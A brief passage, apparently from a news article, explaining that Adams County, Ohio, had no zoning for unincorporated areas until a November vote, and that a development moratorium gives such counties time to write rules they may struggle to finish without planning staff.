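Some places also had few formal ways to object. Adams County, Ohio, had no zoning rules for its unincorporated areas until voters approved them in November, so a developer there didn't have to request rezoning or go through a rezoning hearing. A moratorium gives a county like that time to write rules, but a county with no planning staff may struggle to finish them in six months.
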